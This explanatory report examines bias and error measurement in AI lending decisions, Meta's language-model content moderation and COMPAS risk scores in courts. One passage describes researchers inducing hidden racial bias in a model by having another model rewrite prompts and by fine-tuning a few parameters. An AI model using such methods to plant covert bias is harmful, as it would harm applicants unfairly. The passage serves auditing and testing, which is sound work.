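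To disguise the test, the researchers gave the four applicants profiles of different quality and rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level. When asked an open question about the purpose, the models mentioned a bias test in only 2 percent of their answers. Given a list of possible purposes, they chose "fairness test" for 70 percent of the disguised groups, but also for 74 percent of groups that contained no racial contrast, so the list itself seems to have suggested that answer.

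The order in which applicants were listed affected the rankings at least as much as race did. Applicants listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average. A lender that always lists applicants alphabetically might therefore favor people called Adams over people called Young.

### Equal decisions from unequal internals

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in a personal capacity, studied the models' internal workings as well as their decisions. Their preliminary draft uses 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair have the same credit score, income, loan amount, location and ratio of loan to property value. They differ only in the name, which is associated with Black Americans in one and White Americans in the other. The researchers instructed Google's Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training),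 to answer "approve" or "deny".

Approval rates and the model's confidence were the same for both groups. Confidence was measured by how strongly the model favored one answer over the other, which can reveal a slight bias even when no decision changes.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. For each layer $l$, the researchers computed the average difference between the numbers for the Black version ($h_B$) and the White version ($h_W$) of the $N$ pairs:

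$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^l_{i,B} - h^l_{i,W}\right).$$

The difference grew from layer to layer, until just before the end. The model had evidently registered the names, even though its decisions did not depend on them. To find out whether the stored difference could affect a decision, the researchers added it to an application's own numbers in a chosen layer,

$$\tilde h^l = h^l + d\,\alpha\,\mu^l,$$

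where $d$ is +1 to push toward the Black average and −1 to push toward the White average, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At sensitive layers in the middle of the model, this reversed nearly all the decisions. Pushing in one direction worked much better than pushing in the other, and the stronger direction in Gemma was the weaker one in Qwen2.5.

The researchers used values of $\alpha$ from 5 to 40, which made the intervention many times stronger than the effect of a name alone. The reversals suggest that the model contains information about race in a form that could influence decisions if something disrupted its normal processing. They do not show that an applicant would suffer discrimination, because she will never be judged by a model altered in this way.

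Two further experiments produced bias by means closer to ordinary use. In one, a second language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions until they caused significant bias against applicants with Black names, though they contained no explicit request for it. In the other, the researchers made Gemma consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer. Lenders may rewrite prompts or train a model further on their own data, and they would need to repeat the test after each change because the original result is little evidence of how the altered model behaves.

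### Small gaps between groups and unstable individual decisions

People reveal their background by how they write as well as by their names. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, used two language models to rewrite complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, meant to suggest differences in age, education, income and place. Three systems then decided what remedy each customer should get. One was Jev, which was also included in the moderation tests.

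Complaints written in a style that suggested an older, college-educated or richer writer got slightly more generous treatment. But on the 1,000 complaints reserved for the final test, no gap in the share of people awarded money exceeded half a percentage point. Changes to relevant facts, such as adding a documented bank error, affected the systems at least 49 times as much as style did.

Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. Most of this variation did not favor any group, so an audit that compares only group averages would miss it. Rewriting all complaints in one plain style nearly removed the education and income gaps for GPT-4o-mini, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make individual decisions more stable.

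The rewriting also shows that it is difficult to change only one detail at a time. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites, and one flagged 3.3 percent and the other 11.7 percent for changes of fact that might affect the remedy. Some instability remained among the rewrites that neither model flagged.

### Why the results clash

Priest also mentions earlier audits of language models in loan underwriting that found disparities between otherwise identical applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran list similar contradictions in hiring, where some studies found that models favored women and minorities and others found that they penalized minorities. These studies differed in their models, names, instructions and measures, so nobody can say how much each difference affected the results.

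Newer models may behave differently. Vohra and Ravikiran cite research in which the direction of bias reversed between older and newer models, and every model in JudiFair is older than those in their own audit. But age can't be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues found no improvement over the year their models span, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was included in both of the 2026 tests that seem to disagree most. In one, it flagged every deposit from a sender with a name in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. In the other, Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, it was one of the five models for which no comparison stayed statistically significant after correction.

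The most likely reason is the question the model is asked. A developer who trains a model not to discriminate probably teaches it that an applicant's name is irrelevant to her creditworthiness. But when a loan officer asks the model which deposits could be foreign, the sender's name looks like evidence. A lender could therefore test a model's approvals, find no discrimination, and still ask customers with foreign relatives for more documents.

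The format could matter as well. Ranking applications side by side encourages comparisons that rating them one at a time does not, and a model that must rank identical applications has to order them arbitrarily, such as by their position in the list. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, while the original charitable-aid study forced the models to choose, which may have caused part of the reversal in that study. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the charitable-aid material on their own five models, both effects pointed in the same direction as before, but neither was statistically significant.

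Apparent effects of wording can come from a flaw in the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to fall 0.32 points behind, but in this part of the experiment the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

The studies also apply different statistical standards. JudiFair counts how many comparisons look significant and tests whether chance could produce so many. A model can fail this test because of many small effects, none of which would be convincing alone. Vohra and Ravikiran test whether any particular comparison remains significant after correction, so small effects scattered across groups and formats would not count as a finding. The first method could therefore find pervasive bias in a model where the second finds none.

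A larger experiment could narrow the uncertainty, though running a model more times on the same 12 credit files wouldn't capture the variety of people who apply for loans. Records of real lending cover millions of applicants, but no two of them differ only in name.

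## Moderation systems in use: company figures, appeals and staff accounts

Language models now make many of the moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram that Meta used to pay people to make. The evidence on how well they do comes mostly from Meta, its employees, and users who lost a post or an account, all of whom have a stake in the answer. The Oversight Board has also investigated some cases in detail.

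### From upload to appeal

When Meta's software detects a likely violation in a post that a user is about to publish, it shows a warning, and the user can edit the text. Meta added this feature after the Oversight Board's decision on the "cowardly bot" comment. Over 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered such warnings, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*.

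Other software compares images and videos with banks of material that reviewers have already judged, and acts on any match. This saves people from judging the same picture thousands of times, but it also multiplies their mistakes. In Colombia, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to one of these banks, and the software removed the cartoon across the platform.

Meta uses classifiers, which are models that sort posts into categories, to score content on how likely it is to break a rule, how severe the violation would be and how widely the post is spreading. Meta then leaves the post alone, removes it, limits its reach or queues it for review. In one of the Oversight Board's first cases, a nudity classifier removed an Instagram picture that showed breast cancer symptoms. Meta's rules allowed nudity for this purpose, and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at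 the top of the picture. Meta improved how the software handles such text, and over 30 days in 2023 the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 pieces of content that the software would previously have removed.

A removal can also add a strike to the user's account. Strikes expire after a year, but a user who collects enough of them loses features such as live video and eventually the account, as the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains. Automated removals happen so fast that a user can receive several strikes before being able to contest the first.

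Users can appeal, and some who lose can take the case to the Oversight Board. But an appeal doesn't guarantee that a person will look at the post. During the Israel-Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content from the region, giving more weight to missed violations relative to wrongful removals. The software removed a video about a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, both times because of a classifier score. The Board found that the lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss violations but also led it to remove a great deal of acceptable content about the war.

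### Language models take over reviews

A post in the review queue used to go to a person, often an employee of a contractor such as Accenture. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would give much of this work to "more advanced AI systems" and rely less on contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes these systems as tools built on large language models. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals from users who had lost their accounts. Meta also said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages.

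In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company wanted them to handle nine out of ten for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Summaries of the Financial Times article disagree about when Meta replaced the first half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, while Omni's *Meta hårdsatsar på att låta AI sköta moderering* says 2026.

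In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has consistently beaten its existing systems in all its tests. If The Decoder's date is right, language models were handling half the reviews before Meta published that condition. Meta may have had good results by then, but the ones it had made public were narrow. In 2025 it claimed that language models were outperforming people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

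According to heise online, the models learned from reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals. They may therefore have copied the reviewers' mistakes. Appeal decisions also exist only for posts whose authors appealed. If few Ecuadorians appeal when Meta removes a post that uses "cholo" affectionately, the records will contain few examples of reviewers restoring such posts.

Meta first used Google's Gemini for this work and has since told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, which would need new tests. The Financial Times's sources said Meta was automating mainly to save billions of dollars to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied this and said it was making the change because the models do better work.

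### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that nobody has independently verified these internal results, and that it is unclear how Meta ran the tests, which languages they covered and what counted as an error.

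Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts break a rule. Human reviewers find 800 of the violations and wrongly remove 200 permitted posts. A language model finds 10 percent more violations, or 880. How many permitted posts it removes depends heavily on what Meta means by a mistake.

| What counts as a mistake | Human reviewers | Model, with 13 percent fewer | Permitted posts that the model removes |
|---|---|---|---|
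| A wrongful removal | 200 | 174 | 174 |
| A wrongful removal, as a share of all removals | 20 percent | 17.4 percent | 185 |
| Any wrong decision, including a missed violation | 400 | 348 | 228 |

Under the last definition, Meta's claim would be true even though the model wrongly removed 14 percent more posts than people did. The whole improvement would come from the extra violations the model found. Meta's wording fits the other two definitions better, because Meta lists the violations found as a separate achievement, but a user whose post was removed can't tell which definition Meta used.

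Somebody also has to decide what the right answer was. Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", which is sensible because they probably know the policy better than anyone else. Although humans supply the answers, a model can still outscore ordinary reviewers, because they sometimes disagree with the experienced ones too. But if the experienced reviewers misjudge a word, as Meta did with "tugeges", a model that makes the same mistake is marked correct.

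Meta's statistics on violations can depend heavily on how its reviewers label content. The company estimates the prevalence of violations, meaning how much of what users see breaks the rules, by having reviewers label a sample. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the figure for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributes the increase to changes in reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labelled the sample. Meta now also uses AI to help measure prevalence. If the model that labels the sample is similar to the one that removes posts, both may miss the same violations, and the published figure would then be too low.

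Even a real improvement in accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes in total. Suppose reviewers make 100,000 decisions and get 10 percent of them wrong, or 10,000. A model with 13 percent fewer errors per decision gets 8.7 percent wrong. If it makes 15 percent more decisions, it produces 115,000 × 0.087, or 10,005 mistakes. Such an increase is plausible because Meta says the new systems can add capacity in any language as needed. The additional decisions would also catch violations that nobody would otherwise have reviewed, so the result might still be worthwhile, though users would lose about as many posts by mistake as before.

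### Staff accounts and Meta's reply

Some employees describe a much worse system than Meta's tests suggest. According to The Decoder, one told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly hide them from other users, and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Others complained that Meta does not adequately measure the models' performance. Meta rejects this criticism.

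Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarizes what several Meta employees told the Guardian anonymously in November 2026. They said the company's moderation systems have trouble with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. One employee tried to contact several teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said that even users who know somebody at Meta now struggle to reach a person who can help, particularly in complicated cases.

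The size of the cuts is uncertain. Harrison Dupré reports that some teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) instead reports that layoffs cut some groups *by* half or two-thirds, which would leave as little as a third. Infobae also gives a third as the lower figure.

Meta replied with the 13 and 10 percent figures and added that people can appeal if they think it made the wrong decision. It said the same rules apply to everyone and called claims of political bias in enforcement "baseless".

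Anonymous staff accounts can't establish an error rate, because employees hear about the cases that go wrong, and those whose colleagues have lost their jobs to a system have reasons to dislike it. Employees also see things outsiders can't, such as whether anyone is left to fix a problem. The complaints to the two newspapers are similar, though some may come from the same people.

Meta's figures and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose human reviewers make 900 mistakes in widely used languages and 100 in smaller ones, while the new models make 720 and 150. Total mistakes fall by 13 percent, from 1,000 to 870, but mistakes in the smaller languages rise by 50 percent. Separate results for each language would show whether something like this is happening.

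Numbers from outside the company are scarce and hard to interpret. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. According to Infobae, 514 of these were on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in the whole of 2025. The monthly rate on Meta's platforms was therefore almost five times as high as the year before. (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* treats all 657 as Meta's, which exaggerates the increase.) The rise could reflect more removals, or more people hearing about the group and reporting to it. Infobae warns that the incidents were not necessarily errors, nor necessarily caused by AI.

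### Error rates with different denominators

Meta publishes one overall figure for wrongful removals. It says in its integrity reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produce on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. A rate of 0.1 percent would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion pieces.

The percentage is small partly because Meta divides by everything people post, most of which nobody would think of removing. Suppose users publish a million posts, and a platform removes 5,000 of them, 900 wrongly. It can truthfully report either that it wrongly removed 0.09 percent of all content or that 18 percent of its removals were wrong. The second figure is more useful to someone whose post was removed and who wants to know how likely it is that the platform made a mistake.

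Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta says its error rate stayed about the same in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

Mistakes can also fall because a platform removes fewer posts. Meta loosened its moderation policies in January 2025, and by the end of June its wrongful takedowns had fallen by half and its total removals by as much as half, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If a platform goes from 1,000 removals with 100 mistakes to 500 removals with 50 mistakes, 10 percent of its removals are wrong in both periods. Users still benefit, since half as many lose a post by mistake, and Meta reported that the amount of violating content barely changed in most areas.

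Companies also report how much they detect automatically. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta removed more than 20 million posts under its policy on violent and graphic content, and it caught 97 percent of them before they reached users, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). That percentage shows how fast the software is but not how accurate it is, since wrongly removing protest videos before anyone saw them would also raise it.

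The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language, which could reveal the kind of gap that Meta's employees describe. But the breakdown wouldn't cover Kikuyu or Ecuadorian Spanish.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

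Appeals make someone look at a decision again, but they don't fully solve this problem. The overturn rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses, can differ from the error rate because people don't appeal at random and reviewers sometimes get appeals wrong.

In an invented example, a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 (10 percent) of them wrongly, and its reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

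| Who appeals | Appeals over wrongful removals | Appeals over correct removals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of both groups | 200 | 1,800 | 10 percent |
| 20 percent of the wrongly treated, 2 percent of the rest | 200 | 180 | 53 percent |
| 5 percent of the wrongly treated, 20 percent of the rest | 50 | 1,800 | 3 percent |

The platform makes the same number of mistakes in every row. The middle row describes a platform where users know the rules and complain mainly when they have a good case. In the bottom row, people who know they broke a rule appeal anyway because they lose nothing by it, while many people with a good case have given up on the process.

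Mistakes on appeal distort the figure as well. A platform that let a classifier reject all appeals, as one did in the Al-Shifa case, would have an overturn rate of zero. Its figures would improve if it stopped listening to users altogether. (The Digital Services Act forbids platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means.)

When the Oversight Board took its first case about a banned account, more than 750 people sent comments that met its terms. Many said they couldn't appeal, had never received an explanation, or believed that software had made every decision, including the one on appeal. Some said that Meta had banned them for posting child sexual exploitation content when they hadn't posted any. The comments come from people with grievances, so they can't show how common such bans are. But they are consistent with a Board member's statement in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds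 Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that users with disabled accounts often can't appeal or find the procedure unworkable. Repro Uncensored found a documented response in only 98 of the 296 cases where users reported an appeal, and Infobae notes that nobody knows whether a person wrote those responses.

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. An outside body is a better check on how a company interprets its own rules than another employee is. But its overturn rate is no better an estimate of the platform's error rate, because the people who go to that much trouble are an even smaller and less typical group.

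Overturn rates are more useful for spotting mistakes about particular items. When Meta's software removed the Colombian cartoon, 215 users appealed, and 98 percent of them won. Almost everyone who looked at the cartoon again thought it should stay up, though the figure doesn't show how many of Meta's other removals that month were wrong. The Oversight Board said that such a high rate should have prompted Meta to review the bank. Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took the case, so the software went on removing it despite the successful appeals.

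Appeals against removals also provide no information about violations that stay up. The owner of the banned account had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, who had to raise the matter twice. Most people who receive threats don't know anyone at Meta. The Oversight Board upheld the ban and criticized Meta for taking so long to review clear threats.

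### Context, jokes and changing rules

The successes that Meta reports are mostly in areas where facts can settle the question, such as whether an account belongs to the celebrity it names or whether a shop delivers what it sells. Meta says its new systems stop 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught, and have reduced user reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80 percent. In one case, a system spotted a fake shop by its suspicious web address and unusually low prices. Identifying adult sexual solicitation requires more interpretation, and Meta says its systems find twice as much of it as its review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. These results are impressive if they hold up, but success against fake shops is weak evidence that the systems can judge satire correctly.

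People often repeat hateful or abusive material in order to condemn it. In 2026 the Oversight Board considered two videos of sexual harassment on public transport in India and Brazil, which users had posted to condemn the harassment. The Board told Meta to expand its exceptions and give reviewers clearer guidance on posts that raise awareness, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. The same video could break the rules if someone posted it to humiliate the victim. A reviewer has to infer the poster's purpose from the caption, earlier posts and perhaps knowledge of a local campaign.

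Jokes cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals from users whose posts it had removed as hate speech. Eight in ten of these users chose a new option to explain themselves. Of those, one in three (about 1.9 million) said the post was a joke, and one in five (about 1.1 million) said it was meant to raise awareness. Some were surely making excuses, but their explanations still give a reviewer or a language model information that the post may lack. The Oversight Board recommended the feature for that reason.

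Context can also make a harmless-looking post harmful. In Poland, a user posted a picture of a curtain in the colors of the transgender flag, with text about "curtains that hang themselves" and spring cleaning. The post was an invitation to suicide, and the user's profile included a self-description as transphobic. Meta's automated systems missed all these clues, and the company left the post up. Language models may do better than older classifiers because they can process the text, the picture and the profile together. But Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the Board's co-chairs, write in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humor and coded language. They also welcome the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in smaller languages.

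Moderation rules change faster than most laws, and so does the language they apply to, because users invent new code words once the software detects the old ones. Meta says its new systems can keep up with changing slang. But the systems learned from past decisions, so when a rule changes, Meta has to check that they apply the new definition and not the old one.

Companies can't hire enough people to avoid these problems. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each post and worked 500 hours a quarter would get through 180,000 posts. At that speed, 100 billion posts would need more than half a million reviewers, who would get tired and disagree with each other. The Oversight Board accepts that automation is essential at this volume. In practice, companies have to choose which posts to send to people, and a system that misjudges a word with high confidence won't send them the posts it gets wrong.

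The decisions of Meta's Oversight Board are the closest thing to an authoritative answer on whether a removal from Meta's platforms was right, since no later event can settle the question. But the Board selects cases because they raise important or difficult questions, so the share it overturns can't be used as an error rate. The Board also judges the rules themselves, as it did in the "cowardly bot" case.

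Aswad and colleagues want Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Averages for each region would help, but they would still measure agreement with Meta's own reviewers. If Meta also gave outside researchers a sample of the test posts with the reviewers' decisions, people in Quito and Nairobi could label the same posts and see how often they disagree with the reviewers.

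## Risk scores in criminal courts: case records and field studies

Outsiders can check a court's risk scores more easily than Meta's moderation figures. Scores and arrests are often public records, so journalists and researchers have matched the two for thousands of defendants. Economists have compared sentences before and after judges began receiving scores, and courts in Wisconsin and Utah have let researchers choose at random which cases include a score.

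### How a score is made and how it reaches the judge

Northpointe, which now operates as equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The questionnaire has 137 items, some answered by the defendant and some taken from criminal records. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) gives examples: whether a parent ever went to prison, how many friends take drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that a hungry person has a right to steal. Race is not among the questions. The software produces risk scores from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels "low" (1 to 4), "medium" (5 to 7) or "high" (8 to 10). It also rates needs, such as drug treatment or stable housing.

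Northpointe keeps the formula for its risk score secret. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a weighted sum. Most other tools openly use weighted sums. Virginia's sentencing commission built one for nonviolent offenders by studying 1,500 past cases to find which recorded facts were associated with a new felony conviction within three years. It assigned points for factors including age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal history, and a defendant's score is the total.

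In Wisconsin, the Department of Corrections attaches the COMPAS results to the presentence report, a confidential file on the defendant's background that the judge reads before sentencing. Virginia's judges get a set of worksheets. The cover page shows the recommended sentence range and, just below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which a probation officer or prosecutor ticks if the score is low enough. The score itself is on a later page, given as a number of points with no estimate of how often people with that total reoffend.

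Wisconsin's judges are not supposed to give longer sentences to people with higher scores. They are meant to use COMPAS mainly to decide who is suitable for probation or treatment. But in 2013 Paul Zilly came before a Wisconsin court for stealing a lawnmower and some tools, with a plea deal for a year in county jail. Judge James Babler said that Zilly's risk assessment was "about as bad as it could be", threw out the deal and gave him two years in state prison. (The state's supreme court later allowed judges to consult COMPAS, within limits, in *State v. Loomis*.)

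### What the score predicts and what a sentence is for

Judges sentence people for several purposes. Desert means punishing an offender in proportion to the crime and his blame for it. Deterrence means discouraging him and others from future crimes, protection means keeping him where he can't harm the public, and rehabilitation means helping him change.

A rearrest score is directly relevant only to protecting the public. What the 23-year-old burglar deserves depends on what he did and why. Whether a long sentence would deter other burglars, and how much, depends on how they respond to the threat of prison. Rehabilitation requires knowing what would help him, which is the purpose of the needs ratings. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges to use such tools, told Angwin and colleagues that a man who had molested a small child every day for a year might be rated low-risk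 because he has a job, while a homeless drunk looks high-risk. He considers the risk factors more useful for setting probation conditions than for deciding who goes to prison.

There is still an argument for punishing people with high risk scores more harshly. Most people with the burglar's record get arrested again, so he probably will too. An arrest usually means a crime was committed. Prison would prevent that crime, and preventing it is worth the extra time he would serve.

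Risk scores generalize from other people, so they can miss changes in a defendant's own life. A burglar may have found a job since his arrest, or broken with the friends who took him along. This possibility justifies letting the judge depart from the score when the file contains such information, but it is a poor reason to ignore the score, because a judge who relies on experience also generalizes from other people, and usually from fewer of them.

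A risk score estimates what will happen without an intervention, not what the intervention would change, so the claim that prison would prevent the predicted crime is weaker than it looks. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about cash bail, money that a defendant must deposit to get out of jail before trial. The paper divides defendants into four types: those who would stay out of trouble either way, those who would be arrested either way, those whom bail would keep from committing a crime, and those whom bail would lead to commit one. Of 100 defendants with a 60 percent risk, bail might stop 50 from offending or only 10, and the score would be the same. A prison term does stop most crimes against the public while it lasts, but the prisoner may come out with worse prospects than before.

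Lengthening a sentence to prevent future crimes conflicts most sharply with the idea of deserved punishment when the defendant is young. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin found that 18-year-olds have COMPAS scores for violent reoffending twice as high, on average, as 40-year-olds. Yet courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. *Young and Dangerous*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, calls it perverse that risk tools lead to longer sentences for young offenders than for older ones who did the same thing.

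Defenders of risk scores can reply that what an offender deserves is only a range of sentences, and that a judge may choose within it by risk. Another option is to use scores only to shorten sentences, as Virginia does for nonviolent offenders, so that nobody gets more punishment than the crime deserves. But a 19-year-old may still go to jail while a 45-year-old convicted of the same theft goes home, and the 19-year-old can fairly object that he did nothing worse. In Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders, however, a high score raises the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50, 100 or 300 percent.

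### The Broward County dispute

The best-known test of COMPAS, by ProPublica, used scores from bail decisions, although much of the later debate was about sentencing. ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It matched names and birth dates to later criminal records and counted any new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. In a random check of 400 cases, almost 4 percent of the matches were wrong.

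ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives results for 7,214 people and counts medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The figures below are for the two largest groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
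| False positive rate | 45 percent | 23 percent |
| False negative rate | 28 percent | 48 percent |
| Share of higher scores followed by rearrest | 63 percent | 59 percent |

ProPublica based its case on the false positive and false negative rates. Of the 1,795 black defendants whom the police did not rearrest, 805 had received a higher score, about twice the proportion among white defendants who were not rearrested. Northpointe replied that a higher score was about equally predictive for both groups, and the last row supports this claim. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalyzed the data and found no evidence that the scores predicted differently by race. ProPublica accepted that about 60 percent of higher scores were right in each group but maintained that the wrong ones affected the groups unequally.

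Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right because they divided the same number, the 805 black defendants who got higher scores but were not rearrested, by different totals. Northpointe divided it by all 2,174 black defendants with higher scores, which tells a judge who sees such a score how often it is wrong. ProPublica divided it by all the black defendants who were not rearrested, and one of them might well ask how likely he was to get a higher score. Because 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were rearrested, an imperfect tool could not have equalized every error rate between the two groups.

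ProPublica claimed more than its data supported when it wrote that black defendants were often predicted to be at higher risk than they actually were. In its own analysis, black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants within every risk category. Measured by rearrest, black defendants' COMPAS scores were not too high compared with those of white defendants who had similar scores.

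ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex, with the same number of earlier offences and the same later record. This difference could reflect answers that the comparison left out, such as those about work. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told Angwin and colleagues that leaving out items correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, makes the score less accurate. Even if the score were equally predictive for everyone, that would not settle whether a court should hold joblessness against a defendant.

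The scores failed more clearly in comparing men with women. Among people with a high score, 61 percent of men and 48 percent of women were rearrested within two years. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

*Machine Bias* opens with the risk scores of two defendants. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old, scored 8 after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with armed robbery convictions, scored 3 after shoplifting. Prater was later caught stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics, while Borden had no new charges. The 23-year age gap could explain much of the difference in their scores, though many readers remember the pair as an example of racial bias. In ProPublica's analysis, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a higher score as middle-aged defendants with similar records.

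### Amateur forecasters and errors in the data

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the Broward records to compare COMPAS with people recruited online. Participants read a short description of a defendant and predicted whether that person would be arrested again. They did about as well as COMPAS, and so did a simple formula with two inputs.

equivant disputed the comparison. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the 137 items are needs factors, which the risk model does not use, and that Dressel and Farid had no separate sample on which to validate their results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi raise a different problem. Participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, which judges never do, and in later studies without this feedback people did considerably worse. They also saw only a few relevant facts. A judge has to pick these out from police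 reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court.

The finding about simple formulas has held up better. Other researchers have built tools with two inputs that match COMPAS, and a rule based on age and past missed court dates predicted future missed dates nearly as well as machine learning models with 64 inputs. If most of the predictive power comes from age and past record, a long questionnaire adds little, and it is hard to remove the penalty for youth without losing much of the accuracy.

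Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the Broward files that ProPublica built to study rearrest within two years. Among people it could not follow for two years, ProPublica kept those who had already been rearrested and dropped the rest. This makes the rearrest rates too high, including the 51 and 39 percent above, and inflates the share of people with higher scores who were rearrested. It does not affect the false positive rate, which depends only on people who were not rearrested, so it leaves ProPublica's main finding intact.

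### How policing shapes the answer key

Everyone in the Broward dispute treated rearrest as the true measure of reoffending. Uneven policing distorts that measure and any risk score that counts past arrests.

Suppose two men have each sold drugs ten times and will each sell four more times in the next two years. The police catch one sale in five on the first man's street and one in twenty on the second man's. The first man will have about two arrests on his record, while the second will probably have one or none. The chance of at least one arrest in those two years is 59 percent for the first man and 19 percent for the second. A tool that gives points for past arrests will rate the first man as the greater risk, and later arrests will seem to confirm that rating, even though the two men behave identically.

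If the police catch a larger share of black reoffenders than white ones, a risk score can be equally predictive of arrest for black and white defendants without being equally predictive of crime. Nobody can work out the size of this distortion from court records, because they don't include reoffending that the police missed.

Measuring reoffending by convictions avoids counting people whom the police arrested by mistake, but the result then depends partly on prosecutors' decisions. In Virginia, 12 to 16 percent of nonviolent offenders were convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing, while 33 to 40 percent were charged with one. Most of the charges that did not lead to a felony conviction ended in dismissal or a plea to a lesser offence. Switching from convictions to charges would more than double the apparent risk without any change in behaviour.

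Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes that depend less on the police, such as missed court dates. Records of missed court dates help with bail decisions, where the court wants to know whether the defendant will return, but are of little use for sentencing, when the trial is already over.

### Virginia: what scores did to sentences

Studies of prediction can't show what judges do with a score. The table lists the main field evidence. Only the Virginia study concerns sentencing.

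| Place | Decision | Comparison | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Sentence | Before and after adoption, and on either side of the cutoff | Felony sentences, fiscal years 2000 to 2004 |
| Kentucky | Bail | Before and after a 2011 law | More than a million |
| Dane County, Wisconsin | Bail | Random assignment | 1,891 |
| Utah, four counties | Bail | Random assignment | 9,855 |

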